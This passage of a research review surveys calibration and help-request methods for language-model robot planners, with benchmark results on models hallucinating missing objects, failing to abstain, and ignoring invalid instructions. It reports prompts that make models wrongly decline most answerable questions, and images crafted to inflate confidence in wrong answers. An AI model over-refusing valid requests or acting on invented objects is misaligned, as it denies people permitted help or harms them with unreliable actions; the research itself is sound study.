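All of these methods assume that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration cases. Newer planners such as CoFineLLM still do, since Wang and colleagues calibrate it with tasks drawn at random from the same set of scenarios the robot will face.

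In the 400-case example, a change in the mix of tasks is enough to break the guarantee, even if the planner's behaviour on each kind of task stays the same. With an ε of 0.15, the planner covers 94.7% of ordinary tasks and none with absent objects. If the share of absent-object tasks rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because the family has moved and keeps asking for things it no longer owns, overall coverage falls to 0.7 × 94.7%, or about 66%.

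*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot as reasons a guarantee may not hold after deployment.

Feliren and colleagues measured how moving to new buildings affects the guarantee. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the prediction set contained the correct move at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated in one set of buildings and tested in another, that share fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset. Coverage averaged over individual steps still met its target, but the guarantee for complete routes no longer held.

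Calibrating in simulation creates a similar gap. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 simulated searches to calibrate a robot that looks for objects such as chairs and beds, then tested it in two real apartments. The robot succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 without calibration. Even the uncalibrated robot exceeded the 55% target, so the result is weak evidence that the guarantee carried over. The proof also assumes that a path to the requested object exists, so the guarantee doesn't cover a search for a bed in an apartment without one, however closely the simulation matches the apartment.

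Some methods correct for a known change. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) provides coverage when the proportions of known groups change, so it could handle the rise from 10% to 30% if the software could tell the groups apart. More general corrections give extra weight to calibration cases that resemble the new tasks. According to *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), earlier versions assumed that the correct weights were known or that estimates of them had certain properties. The paper's method estimates the weights from unlabelled examples of the new tasks and allows for some error in those estimates.

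These corrections assume that, for a given input, each answer is as likely to be correct as it was during calibration. A worsening detector breaks this assumption for a text-only planner. The list "knives, sink, sponge, dishwasher" may have been right 99% of the time during calibration and only 80% a year later. The text is the same, so giving different weights to different texts can't correct for the change.

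In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) instead use a diffusion model to generate data for the new environment, and leave a margin for differences between the generated data and reality. Their simulated robots stayed safe under several kinds of change. For a home robot, the generated data would have to include false detections and kitchens without dishwashers, and someone would have to estimate how much the generated kitchens might differ from real ones.

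If nobody knows what will change, the software can keep adjusting the threshold while the robot works. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that such methods guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream of data. They also require the correct answer after each task, but a robot that puts knives into a cabinet may record the task as a success unless someone corrects it. Even with perfect feedback, good results on a long run of ordinary tasks can offset failures on every task where the dishwasher is missing.

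## How planners behave when a needed object is missing

A help trigger's failure to detect missing objects would matter little if planners usually reported that the objects were missing. Researchers have tested whether planners do this by giving models tasks that require an absent object and recording what the models do. Most of these tests used simulators or still photographs, and almost none recorded the models' confidence.

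### Plans made from an incomplete list

Chakraborty and colleagues took household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and altered the text that the planner receives. They made 2,574 altered prompts, using four kinds of change:

- adding an absent object to the instruction, such as a warning not to bump into a printer while shelving books
- removing an object that the task needs from the scene description
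- replacing object names in the scene description with synonyms
- replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that a planner might have to wash clothes in a room with only a table, a cupboard and a plate

They gave the prompts to 12 language models, which had to turn each one into a formal goal, and they measured hallucination in two ways. CHAIR is the share of objects in the output that are absent from the scene description. If a plan names four objects and one is absent, the score is 25%. The other measure, POPE, starts from the objects that the researchers know are missing and gives the share that the output mentions anyway. If the washing machine and the soap are both missing and the plan includes only the washing machine, the score is 50%. (This adapts the yes-or-no questions of the POPE benchmark for images.)

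The table shows six of the models in VirtualHome. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original task: CHAIR | Needed object removed: CHAIR | Needed object removed: POPE | Unrelated scene: CHAIR | Unrelated scene: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 22.8 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 7.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 16.6 | 45.5 | 14.4 | 40.1 |
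| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 22.4 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 2.2 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 20.1 |

On the original tasks, these models rarely invented anything. But when a needed object was missing, most used it anyway in a third to a half of cases. A larger model didn't necessarily do better, since Llama 3.3 70B used more of the removed objects than Llama 3 8B. The 70B model did ignore absent objects more often when the instruction mentioned them only in passing.

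Hallucination rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions describe the task more literally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used none of the missing objects there, even with an unrelated scene.

In one laundry task, Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the washing machine and the soap. Models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap, which the researchers attribute to how often objects appear together in training text. The washing machine is also much more important to the task, and models generally invented central objects more often than minor ones. We can't tell the two explanations apart from this example, but either would make a dishwasher a likely object for models to invent when someone wants clean dishes.

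The invented objects could be detailed. When a task involved putting "the books" into a carton and the list contained no books, one plan included two books, each with its own identifier.

Some of the hallucinations in these figures would be harmless. In the printer example, the planner's goal was to avoid touching the printer, and a robot meets that goal even if there is no printer. The rates for added objects therefore overstate the danger. Removing a needed object is the better test for a household robot, because the plan then depends on something that isn't there.

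### Using the wrong object instead

A plan without invented objects can still be wrong, as with the planner that turned on a shower because there was no washing machine. In another example, the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model correctly output that there was no cat and that it couldn't fulfil the goal, but it then switched to the goal of picking up some clothes, so the robot would still have acted.

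Chakraborty and colleagues counted how often models declined or returned an empty plan when they hadn't invented anything. When the scene was unrelated to the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74% of these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66%. When only a needed object was removed, the rates were 20% and 6%.

The second pair of figures probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the study counts only an empty plan as correct whenever a needed object is missing. A robot asked to put clothes and soap in the washing machine could reasonably load the clothes and report that there is no soap.

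### Text, images or both

The main experiments used only text. In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models the scene as an image, as text, or as both. They used only the prompts that add an absent object to the instruction, because the other changes would have required new images. The table shows the share of absent objects that the models used.

| Model | Image | Text | Both |
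|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama Vision 11B | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

All three models did slightly worse with an image alone than with a list. Having both helped, but each model still used about a quarter to a third of the absent objects. The list and the image agreed in this test, so it doesn't show which one a model would follow if a detector wrongly added a dishwasher to the list and only the image contradicted it.

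### Missing objects and ambiguous ones

Yeke and colleagues tested whether vision-language models abstain when they should. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, contains 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. Every instruction calls for abstention, for one of eight reasons:

- the object is missing
- several objects fit the description
- the instruction is too vague
- it depends on personal taste
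- it is physically impossible
- it needs a sense the robot lacks
- it contradicts itself
- the desired result is already true, as when someone asks the robot to turn off a monitor that is off

Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each written response as a plan or an abstention. Its labels matched those of human judges on 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses.

| Model | Missing object | Ambiguous object | All eight categories |
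|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 12.9% |

The best model abstained on 39.0% of all instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, abstained on only 16.5%. The models differed especially widely when objects were missing.

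On average, the six models abstained in 41.3% of cases with missing objects and 2.6% of cases with ambiguous ones. One might expect the reverse from KnowNo, whose help trigger works best on ambiguous instructions. If there were several similar wooden blocks on the table, the models usually picked one, but they were much more likely to abstain when there was no block.

However, the missing objects in RoboAbstention were unusually easy to doubt, because the model that described each photograph also had to suggest absent objects that would be "surprising or implausible" in that kind of scene. A rubber duck on a workbench qualifies, but a dishwasher in a kitchen wouldn't. The benchmark therefore doesn't test prior-consistent hallucinations (hallucinated objects that would be expected in the scene), and the abstention rates would probably be lower if it did.

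*VLN-NF* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that follow route instructions. It edits the instructions so that the object named at the end of the route is plausible but isn't there. The robot has to explore the area before it can report the object missing, since one camera view isn't enough to tell.

Yeke and colleagues also used a language model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by behaviour. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily between possible objects. In 430 cases, about 8% of the failures, it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box. In another 287, it planned to search for the object and then continue with the task.

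A robot that looks for a missing note and reports back if it can't find one is behaving sensibly, because the photograph shows only part of the room and the prompt says the robot can move around. The judging model's instructions count some plans to search as abstention, so the classification may depend on the wording of the answer.

### Questions people ask a robot

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to watch videos recorded inside homes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% couldn't be answered from the videos, so a robot should turn them down. Some of these were ambiguous, asked about matters of taste or lacked necessary information, so the share that involved absent objects is presumably much lower. The participants had also just seen the rooms, and people giving instructions from memory might mention absent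 objects more often.

The researchers then built AbstainEQA, a benchmark with 1,636 questions that call for abstention and 1,636 that can be answered. The category closest to a missing dishwasher is false presupposition, such as asking what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. The table shows how often models and people correctly abstained.

| | False presupposition | Ambiguous reference | All categories |
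|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.2% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7% | 4.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The questions were fair, since people could usually tell from the same videos that the teddy bear wasn't there. The four models again abstained more often when a question contained a false assumption than when it contained an ambiguous reference, although both rates were close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

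The test involves answering questions rather than planning. A false answer about a teddy bear is only text, whereas a robot that goes to fetch the teddy bear may discover that it isn't there.

### Does more reasoning help?

In most of these results, models caught fewer missing objects when they reasoned more. In VirtualHome, with an unrelated scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 61.9% of the missing objects with reasoning on and 47.1% with it off. Yeke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini at four reasoning levels, and its abstention rate for missing objects fell from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the highest level. On AbstainEQA, reasoning reduced correct abstentions from 31.3% to 21.7% for the largest Qwen3-VL model, though the smallest one improved slightly.

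Some of the written reasoning suggests how this happens. In a laundry task, a small model wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list but was "implied" because the task involved loading clothes into it, then added the machine to its plan. The extra reasoning produced a justification for ignoring the list. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its output, so this example is only suggestive. It still raises a concern about methods such as introspective planning, which have the planner write an explanation before it scores the options.

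Training a model on examples of abstention can also give misleading results. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise questions that call for abstention, and it caught 83% of them. But it did equally well when they trained it with random images, and slightly better when they removed the images. The model had learned which wordings usually call for abstention. "Put the knives in the dishwasher" is worded the same whether or not the kitchen has a dishwasher, so this kind of training wouldn't help a planner notice that the dishwasher is missing.

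### Models that output movements directly

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, without a written plan to inspect. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of these models on simulated tasks whose instructions couldn't be carried out. The instructions contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. The benchmark has 1,413 of these tasks, each in two versions, with and without a prompt to check the instruction first.

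Each run with an invalid instruction has a matching run with a valid one. Both runs use the same model, scene and starting positions, so comparing them shows whether the model changes its behaviour when the instruction stops making sense.

When the instruction named absent objects, the models still completed the original task 64.3% of the time, compared with about 90% for the matching valid instructions. For example, a model that had learned to put a soup can in a basket might do so even when someone asked for an object that wasn't on the table.

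This is closer to ignoring the instruction and repeating a familiar task than to hallucinating an object, because the robot moves a real one. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) provides a more direct example. When the salad dressing was removed, the model still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on empty air. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

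A robot can also keep pursuing the invalid goal but fail for some other reason, such as a poor grasp. Hou and colleagues call this "failed persistence." Anyone who looked only at the outcome might mistake it for a refusal.

To detect failed persistence, the researchers selected cases in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction but didn't complete the original task with the invalid one. They then compared the movements in the two runs. One measure is how far the gripper moved towards the original target:

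approach ratio = distance closed in the invalid run / distance closed in the valid run

The ratio has a maximum of 1. If the gripper moved 40 cm closer to the target in the valid run and 28 cm closer in the invalid one, the ratio is 0.7. The averages for the eight models were between 0.59 and 0.74. Another measure compares the gripper's path over the first 20 actions:

similarity = exp(−average gap between the paths / 10 cm)

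The averages here were between 0.65 (a gap of roughly 4 cm) and 0.85 (roughly 2 cm). The models also reduced the strength of their movements by only 13 to 37%, so on average they weren't stopping.

These averages cover all four kinds of invalid instruction, and individual runs varied a lot. Some of the early similarity may come from starting in the same position above the same table. The results are strong evidence that failure isn't the same as refusal, but they don't show that every failed run was an attempt to reach the original target.

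### Telling the planner to check

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline. In the main RoboAbstention tests, the prompt described the robot's abilities and asked the model what it would do to complete the task, but didn't mention declining. This omission may partly explain the low abstention rates.

Yeke and colleagues tried three other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions. The first listed reasons to abstain, the second gave examples, and the third did both.

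| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| List of reasons | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These gains are very large, but all 1,000 instructions called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The experiment doesn't measure how often the new prompts would make a robot refuse a valid request.

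AbstainEQA does allow this comparison, because half of its questions can be answered. Wu and colleagues tried a short prompt stating that a question might require abstention and a detailed one listing the possible reasons for abstaining. They tested both prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers from recorded images, and on a simulated robot that explores before answering. The last column below is derived from the precision and recall they report.

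| Model and prompt | Correctly declined | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed | 62% | 41% |
| Exploring robot, original | 27% | 21% |
| Exploring robot, short | 82% | 65% |
| Exploring robot, detailed | 99% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, the exploring robot declined almost everything. The short prompt made Qwen2.5-VL-7B much more cautious overall, but barely better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

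Suppose people ask this model 100 questions and it should decline 32 of them, as in the survey. At the rates in the table, the short prompt would lead it to decline about 15 more of those 32, but also about 33 more of the 68 it should answer.

The prompt to check the instruction had mixed effects on the eight models that output movements, and none improved on all of Hou and colleagues' measures of movement. With the prompt, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but it also completed valid tasks 20.2 points less often. For π0-FAST, the reductions were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models in general. They also can't reply in words, so even a model that recognised the problem could only stop moving or do something else.

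The planners in RoboAbstention are newer and more capable than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may lose much less performance on valid tasks. Giving them the same prompts with an equal number of ordinary requests would test this. Until this is tested, the 93.6% is evidence that a planner can be made to abstain, but not that it can distinguish requests it should decline from those it should carry out.

### A test with a newer model

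Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than those in the studies above. They used it in three planning systems for household tasks such as preparing a meal or putting away groceries. In some of the 1,350 simulated episodes, they removed an object the task needed. The robot was supposed to look in likely places, report that the object was missing and finish the rest of the task.

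Hallucinated objects almost disappeared, occurring in one of 450 episodes (0.2%) with one system and in none with the other two.

The newer model is only one possible reason. Chakraborty and colleagues required a complete goal from a single block of text, while these planners could act, observe the result and adjust. The count also leaves out objects that the robot's memory wrongly listed because they had since moved or disappeared. Those errors are like false entries in a scene description, so we can infer little from the result about how a newer planner handles a wrong list. Many of the episodes also had no missing object.

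The systems most often failed by leaving an object undelivered, putting it in the wrong place or skipping a step such as turning off a lamp. Still, all three scored lower for completing tasks efficiently when a needed object was missing. ReAct, which chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, had the largest drop, 14.0 percentage points. In some of its failed episodes, it kept exploring and went back to places it had already searched. This wastes time but is much safer than putting knives into a cabinet.

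Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with an older exploring robot. The average number of camera images it processed rose from 36 to 51 when questions called for abstention.

### Were the planners confident?

Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Yeke and colleagues recorded confidence scores or ran a help trigger on their test cases, and neither did AbstainEQA or ConflictVLA-Bench. Yeke and colleagues classify 702 of GPT-5.4's failures as "overconfident grounding", but a language model assigned that label by reading the written responses.

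A planner that fails to abstain can still be very uncertain. In the earlier example where the dishwasher scored 0.55 and a report that it was missing scored 0.40, KnowNo would ask for help. But a planner that has to give one answer would probably choose the dishwasher, and a benchmark would record a failure, just as it would if the dishwasher had scored 0.94.

GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous instructions in RoboAbstention. But a planner that writes "I will take the block on the right" may have assigned almost the same probability to the left one, and KnowNo is designed to detect such splits. A help trigger might therefore perform far better on these instructions than the abstention rates suggest. The same could be true in some cases where the needed object is missing.

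Yeke and colleagues also gave each model 100 of the instructions ten times and checked whether it acted or abstained. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent. It rarely abstained, so it probably acted every time on most of these instructions. But it could have chosen a different object each time, so its consistency doesn't show high confidence in any particular step.

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence measures, including the score of KnowNo's top option, with whether robots succeeded at kitchen and tabletop tasks, but did not focus on missing objects. The paper's own measure combines how clear a task is, how familiar it is and how likely the plan is to succeed. It has no separate term for whether the objects exist.

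The missing experiment would be fairly simple because Chakraborty and colleagues' prompts with a removed object already have matching originals, with the same instruction and a complete scene description. Researchers could set KnowNo's threshold on ordinary tasks, run it on both versions of each prompt and compare how often the robot asks for help. They would also need to read the robot's questions, because a robot that asks which dishwasher rack to use has not detected that the dishwasher is missing.

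## Whether better confidence scores would expose hallucinated objects

The problem may be the confidence scores rather than the help trigger. If a planner gave an option that relies on a missing dishwasher a score of 0.35 instead of 0.94, another option could pass the threshold and the robot would ask for help. Several research groups have built scores that might lower confidence in such cases. Some separate uncertainty about what the model sees from uncertainty about what to do. Others test whether an answer depends on the image, or are trained on a robot's past failures.

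### Separate scores for seeing and deciding

KnowNo's score combines doubt about whether the model has recognised the objects correctly with doubt about whether the step is a good one. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately, using LLaVA-1.5 as the planner for driving tasks such as "turn right at the stop sign".

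The perception score comes from a classifier attached to the model's vision encoder. For each object, the classifier spreads a total of 1 over a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and stop sign. The researchers ran it on 3,000 objects from a driving simulator and recorded a nonconformity score for each one. KnowNo starts with a failure rate and finds a threshold. Bhatt and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with the threshold that leaves only the top class in the prediction set and then finding how often such a set would be right:

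c* = 1 − second-highest class score

perception score = share of calibration objects with a nonconformity score below c*

For example, if the classifier gives "car" 0.90 and "truck" 0.06, c* is 0.94. If 97% of the calibration objects had nonconformity scores below 0.94, the perception score is 0.97.

After the planner writes a plan, the software gives it a list of traffic rules and asks whether the plan follows them. The raw decision score is the probability that the planner answers "yes". To calibrate this score, the researchers generated plans for 400 simulated scenes and tested them with a model checker, a program that compares a formal version of a plan with logical rules. One of the ten rules is that the car must wait if there is a pedestrian. Formal checking can be slow, so on the road the robot relies only on the calibrated score.

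If the perception score is below 0.7, the robot turns the camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly, then takes a new picture. It repeats this until the score is high enough. The table shows the results for real driving scenes.

| Set-up | Perception score | Decision score | Chance that a plan follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | – |
| Original model, second look | 0.936 | 0.306 | 31.6% |
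| Further training, second look | 0.936 | 0.931 | 93.3% |
| Further training on clear images only, second look | 0.936 | 0.955 | 95.9% |

The perception score is higher partly because the robot keeps looking until the score passes. The second look barely raised the decision score. Most of the improvement came from further training on plans that passed the rule check, and leaving doubtful images out of that training added 2.6 percentage points.

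The decision score also worked well as a filter. Four of 50 plans broke a rule, and all four scored below 0.7, so the robot could have avoided every violation by refusing plans below that score. If the average score of 0.955 covers the same 50 plans, at most seven scored below 0.7, so the robot would have refused at most three plans that broke no rule. But with only four violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%.

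### An absent object and a fixed list of classes

The class scores always add up to 1, and Bhatt and colleagues don't describe a class for "none of these". A kitchen version with the classes "dishwasher", "oven" and "fridge" would have to assign a cabinet front to one of them. If it gave "dishwasher" 0.90 and "oven" 0.06, the perception score would be 0.97, as for the car, and the robot wouldn't look again. The 97% applies only to objects like those in the calibration data, all of which belonged to a class on the list. Adding a "none of these" class would help if the training and calibration data included cabinets that look like dishwashers.

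The perception score also doesn't cover objects that appear only in the instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the task mentions a traffic light, but the picture shows only a truck and a car. The perception scores are correctly high because the model has recognised both vehicles, but the decision score is low, so the robot would not carry out the plan.

In this example, a better score exposed an absent object, but a single example doesn't show how often the method works. The follow-up question may have helped. Under one rule, the car should move forward if there is neither a stop sign nor a traffic light, so the planner must consider which of these are present to apply the rules. KnowNo's question about which option is correct doesn't require this.

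Another example shows that recognizing that an object is missing isn't enough. The instruction was to turn right at the stop sign, but the scene had no stop sign, only a red light and people crossing. The original model planned to pay attention to the stop sign and turn. After ordinary further training, the model wrote that there was no stop sign, then planned to drive forward despite the pedestrians. Only the model trained on clear images planned to wait for a green light before turning.

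### Does the answer depend on the image?

If a model would name a dishwasher even without a picture, its answer is probably a guess from its prior. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) built a confidence score around this idea. They ran five vision-language models on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, once with the real image and once with a black one. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct.

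For questions that the model answered correctly, the training includes this penalty:

penalty = max(0, margin − (confidence with real image − confidence with black image))

Suppose the margin is 0.20. If the probe gives an answer a confidence of 0.85 with the real image and 0.80 with the black one, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.15. The probe can reduce the penalty by giving lower confidence to internal states that resemble those produced by a black image. In use, the probe needs only the real image and produces its score before the model starts writing an answer.

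The researchers compared this probe with one of the same type trained without the black images. Averaged over the five models, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one was 78.6% with this probe and 76.6% with the other, and the calibration error was 0.071 rather than 0.093. Asking the models whether their answers were true did much worse on the first measure, at 55.7%.

The gain was smallest on POPE's questions about objects. The researchers think this is because a probe can learn much of this task from language priors alone. They didn't test robots, and the method needs access to a model's internal states, so a robot maker couldn't use it with a model available only through an online service.

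This score should catch the error when the planner assumes there is a dishwasher without looking. It could easily miss the error when the planner mistakes a cabinet for a dishwasher, because that answer depends on the image and would change if the image were black. In the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, about two thirds of the hallucinated objects depended on something in the picture.

A text-only planner has a similar problem, with an empty scene description in place of the black image. If a detector has wrongly listed a dishwasher in the description, emptying it would probably lower the planner's confidence a lot. The planner would then pass the test because it had relied on the false entry.

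### Training models to state their visual confidence

Two other methods train the model itself to state how sure it is. Zhao and colleagues did this by blurring objects. Their software finds the object that a question is about, adds noise to that part of the picture and leaves the rest clear. The amount of noise determines the confidence that the model should state:

noise steps = maximum steps × (1 − confidence / 100)

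With a maximum of 500 steps, for example, a target of 80% means 100 steps of noise and a target of 20% means 400. The model first learns to state the target confidence, then learns to prefer it to its opposite, such as 80% over 20%. The table shows the results on POPE for absent objects that would fit the picture.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Highest-confidence answer correct before | After |
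|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.38 | 0.24 | 28% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.48 | 0.39 | 4% | 72% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 27% | 61% |

All four models improved, but the two Qwen models' errors remained very large. Blurring the object itself was important, since adding noise to the whole picture didn't improve calibration.

The training examples teach the model to be less confident when an object is hard to see. When a dishwasher is missing, however, the planner may have a sharp picture of a cabinet, with no blurred region to lower its confidence. The gains on POPE suggest that the training carries over to absent objects to some degree, but the method doesn't teach this directly.

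VL-Calibration, the method from Xiao and colleagues, trains a model to describe the image, state its confidence in that description, reason about the problem and then state its confidence in the reasoning. The software combines the two figures with a harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If the visual confidence is 0.3 and the reasoning confidence is 0.9, the combined score is 0.45, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average. High reasoning confidence therefore can't fully make up for low visual confidence.

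The researchers had no labels showing which image captions were correct, so as a substitute they hid 80% of the image patches and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the caption changed. A caption counts as visually certain if hiding the patches changes these probabilities a lot and the model's uncertainty about each word was low before they were hidden. On 1,500 captions, with correctness judged by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, this measure ranked a correct caption above a wrong one about 75% of the time.

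Training on 12,000 problems reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the best competing method. The model also answered more problems correctly. Splitting the confidence score in two made almost no difference on its own, so the gain came from training the visual score separately. When the pictures were removed from the mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence was 0.22, down from 0.70 before training.

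The improvement was smaller on everyday photographs, where the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 58% to 70%. A robot could use such a score, but it would still miss many errors or ask many unnecessary questions. Removing the whole picture is also an easier test than removing only a dishwasher from it, because in the second case the planner still has a detailed picture of a kitchen.

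### What stated confidence leaves out

If a planner describes a dishwasher next to the sink and then states 95% confidence in its plan, one would expect that confidence to depend on the description. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* by replacing parts of a model's written response with different text and having it state its confidence again. They treated confidence as nearly unchanged if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of confidence probabilities was at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often confidence was nearly unchanged for Qwen3-VL-4B on four mathematical benchmarks.

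| Replaced text | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

VL-Calibration made the model's confidence more accurate on average but less dependent on what the model had just written. With the larger 8B model, the change for image descriptions was much smaller, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

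In a second test, the researchers blocked the model's access to its own description, reasoning and answer. This lowered the 4B model's average confidence by 0.043 before VL-Calibration training and raised it by 0.012 afterwards. The trained model's confidence also didn't consistently fall after hesitant phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in more than half of its responses.

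Yang and colleagues also compared correct text with text containing one deliberate error, such as a wrong colour or object. Average confidence was only about 0.05 higher for the correct text, and models were least sensitive to errors in the image description. A false sentence about a dishwasher might therefore barely lower the confidence score that follows it.

The model's confidence fell sharply when Xiao and colleagues removed the picture, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues, it still had the image and the question. It could have based its confidence on those directly, or on how difficult such problems usually are, without using its written description. Such confidence scores could be well calibrated on average, but a robot needs a score that falls when a particular description is wrong. Yang and colleagues mostly used mathematics problems, so their tests don't show how large the effect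 would be for household plans.

Confidence scores are also vulnerable to deliberate tampering. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed that altered images can make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing any answer. A confidence score can therefore change independently of the answer it is supposed to measure. The result doesn't predict everyday errors, because nobody is likely to tamper with an ordinary kitchen photo.

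### Help triggers learned from past failures

Models that output movements directly don't give a person options to choose from, but researchers can record which movements failed and train a separate trigger for help requests on the results.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses π0-FAST, a model that outputs robot movements as a series of tokens. For each token, the software records the probability, how widely the probabilities spread over the alternatives, and two estimates of uncertainty, one meant to reflect ambiguity in the data and the other gaps in what the model has learned. A small network reads these measurements for the whole series and predicts whether the robot needs help.

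The network learns from human labels. In one version, an expert marks every step that doesn't contribute to the task. In another, which takes less labeling effort, people record only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The researchers tested both in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. They used 160 attempts in familiar set-ups and 469 with new positions or unfamiliar objects. The table compares the version trained on individual steps with a fixed uncertainty threshold set by conformal prediction.

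| Set-up | Trigger | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Learned | 78% | 80% |
| | Fixed threshold | 82% | 32% |
| Changed | Learned | 43% | 73% |
| | Fixed threshold | 75% | 45% |

In familiar set-ups, the learned trigger caught nearly as many problems with far fewer unnecessary requests. When the set-up changed, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. After training on both kinds of set-up, it caught 70%, so it benefits from examples of the failures it will face.

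Karli and colleagues describe no test in which they removed the target object. An unfamiliar object is still one the robot can see and grasp. The network also receives only the uncertainty of the action tokens, so it could easily miss a confident movement towards empty space unless its training data contained a recognisable pattern from similar failures.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, instead use the action model's internal state, which reflects the camera image and the instruction, along with readings such as the position of the gripper. Their method estimates how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations. Each demonstration step gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the situation. If a situation occurs only once, the network can reproduce its list exactly. If it occurs many times, each time with a different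 list, the best prediction is the average, which is close to 0:

expected squared value of each prediction = 1 / number of occurrences

The expected value is 1 for a situation that occurs once and 0.01 for one that occurs 100 times, so a high value means that the situation is unfamiliar to the robot. A simple formula then converts these values into a probability of success. Its two adjustable numbers are set using a small set of attempts known to have succeeded or failed.

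Halfway through simulated task attempts with the action model π0.5, a failed attempt looked riskier than a successful one 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard classifier trained on the same labelled attempts. In a separate test, an expert control program briefly took over in the riskiest 10% of attempts, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. When the program helped in a similar share of randomly chosen attempts, the success rate was 89.7%.

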